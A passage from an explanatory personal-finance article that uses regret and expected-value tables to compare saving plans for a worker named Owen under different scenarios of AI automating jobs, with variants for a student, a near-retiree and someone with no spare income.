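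The table's best argument for the mixed plan is that it is never more than 2.4 points behind the winner, while the ordinary plan and the save hard plan each fall about 7 points behind under some set of odds. This comparison applies Savage's group rule from earlier, treating each of the four rows as a committee member. Removing the spend now plan wouldn't change the result here, because that plan never comes first.

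### What Owen decides

Before he compares averages, Owen requires each plan to leave him at least three months of living costs in cash if his wages stop at the end of 2028 or later. The ordinary plan and the spend-now plan fail that test. The mixed plan only just passes, with $9,000.

He chooses the mixed plan from the two that remain, unless he thinks early AI without support is likely enough to satisfy the formula for saving hard. He can switch from the mixed plan to saving hard within a month or two by taking extra shifts and finding a flatmate, but he can't get back the evenings he would lose by saving hard from the start. Each year on the mixed plan leaves him with $9,300 less cash than saving hard would, so he uses the same trigger as Ruth and will start saving hard if his employer gives a departing colleague's work to software.

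*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, the post that proposed the rule of thumb about scaling savings to the odds, makes an exception for people who expect AI to automate their job soon. It suggests that savings would be worth more to them, and that being able to change jobs quickly might be worth even more. This supports the mixed plan's buffer and its short courses.

The buffer should stay in cash because Owen might need it within two years. A commenter on *Rational retirement plans* points out that the stock market has never fallen over a 20-year period but has fallen over 10-year ones.

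### When a mixed plan loses to both extremes

Mixing works for a cash buffer because the first few months of cover are the most useful, so half a buffer gives more than half the protection. But mixing fails when half of something achieves nothing. The usual example is a student who abandons a degree after two years, with debts but no qualification. Half the deposit on a flat and an abandoned citizenship application are other examples.

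Suppose Owen has $8,000 that he can either spend on a two-year certificate or keep as a buffer. The figures are invented and show how many points each use adds to his score.

| Use of the $8,000 | Early AI | Late AI | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole certificate | 0 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Whole buffer | 20 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Half of each, if half a certificate is worth nothing | 14 | 3 | 27 | 8.5 |
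| Half of each, if half a certificate is worth half | 14 | 18 | 12 | 16 |

If half a certificate is worth nothing, splitting the money is the worst choice on both regret and the average. It does worse than putting all the money in the buffer in both scenarios, so no probabilities could justify it. Splitting becomes the best choice on both measures if half a certificate is worth half as much as a whole one. It is best on regret only if half a certificate adds more than 7 points when AI comes late, and best on the average only if it adds more than 13.

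When something works only if he finishes it, Owen should fund it fully or leave it out. He can still prepare in two ways by doing one after the other, for example by building three months of cash before he enrols. He can also look for a smaller course that is complete in itself. His mixed plan uses 60-hour courses so that he has something to show an employer each year even if he stops.

### The same choice at 19, at 60 and with no spare income

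**For a 19-year-old student**, the mixed plan ranks first, the ordinary plan a close second, save hard third and spend now last. Her degree is her main asset, so the mixed plan must let her finish it on time. It adds some paid experience, a small reserve and a written right to return if she takes leave. The experience matters because a first job may be hard to find. Fed Communities' *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* reports that 15% of adults under 30 were out of work and cited difficulty finding a job.

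Saving hard would mean working when she should be studying. At $15 an hour after tax, 500 hours would earn her $7,500, enough for two and a half months of costs like Owen's, but the work could keep her from finishing her degree. She has little reason to hurry with retirement saving, because if she skips $50 a month from 19 to 24, she can make it up by saving an extra $16 a month until she is 65. Spend now comes last because for her it means borrowing or dropping out.

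**For a 60-year-old near retirement**, the save-hard plan moves to first place, the mixed and ordinary plans are nearly tied behind it, and the spend-now plan is last. She would normally retire in about 2032, so she has little or no pay left to lose in the gradual and late scenarios. AI threatens her wages mainly if it comes early, in the last years when she can still save.

Workers aged 55 to 64 in Vanguard's plans have a median balance of $107,269. If she lost her job at 60 and spent $3,000 a month until she could claim a reduced Social Security pension at 62, she would use $72,000 of that balance, before tax. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College finds that retiring later greatly reduces how much a household needs to save. But early AI could prevent her from working until 70, so she shouldn't count on that to make up a shortfall. Owen could close a $26,000 gap for $33 a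 month, but closing it over five years would cost her about $4,750 a year.

The mixed plan loses most of its purpose at her age because she can already withdraw retirement money without the 10% penalty, and a course has little time to pay for itself. She can get the useful part of the plan by holding a year or two of spending in cash within her retirement account. If she has far more than the median, saving hard is no longer her first priority, and she has a good reason to travel while she is healthy.

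**For a person with no spare income**, a very small version of the mixed plan ranks first, the ordinary plan second and "spend now" third, because spending more would require borrowing. Saving hard would mean going short of food or heating, so advice to save more is of little use. According to the Federal Reserve, 86% of adults who always have money left at the end of the month have three months of expenses saved, compared with 13% of those who never have money left.

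Small sums can still prevent a crisis. In 2025, 6% of savers in Vanguard's plans made a hardship withdrawal, and the median amount was $1,900. A realistic first target is $500, perhaps from a tax refund. The other steps, which cost nothing, are to take free training, claim every available benefit, and refuse new fixed payments. Some disability benefits limit savings, so anyone who receives them should check the limit before building a reserve.

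### Common errors in building the table

- **Letting a point mean different things in different columns.** Adding 10 to every plan in one column doesn't change the regrets or the ranking by expected value. Stretching the gaps between plans does. If Owen doubled the gaps in early without support because that scenario frightens him, the mixed plan's largest regret would rise to 26 and save hard would win.
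- **Spending the same dollar twice.** Every plan has to fit the money available. It is easy to count $3,000 as both a buffer and a retirement contribution, and the mixed plan, with the most parts, is where this happens most easily.
- **Giving only the favorite plan the cheap improvements.** Owen could add a slightly larger buffer and some free courses to the ordinary plan. If that raised its score in early without support from 30 to 40, its largest regret would fall from 25 to 15, better than save hard.
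- **Assuming perfect discipline.** If there is more than a 25% chance that Owen drifts from the mixed plan back to the ordinary one, its expected score in early without support falls below 39 and save hard wins on regret. But he might abandon saving hard as well. With a 30% chance of drifting back from either plan, mixed wins again, with a largest regret of 9.1 against 13.6.
- **Changing the scores after seeing the winner.** Owen should fill in every score before he calculates anything, then ask a friend who knows him to do the same without seeing his. If their tables pick different plans, he should find the scores that cause the difference and discuss those.
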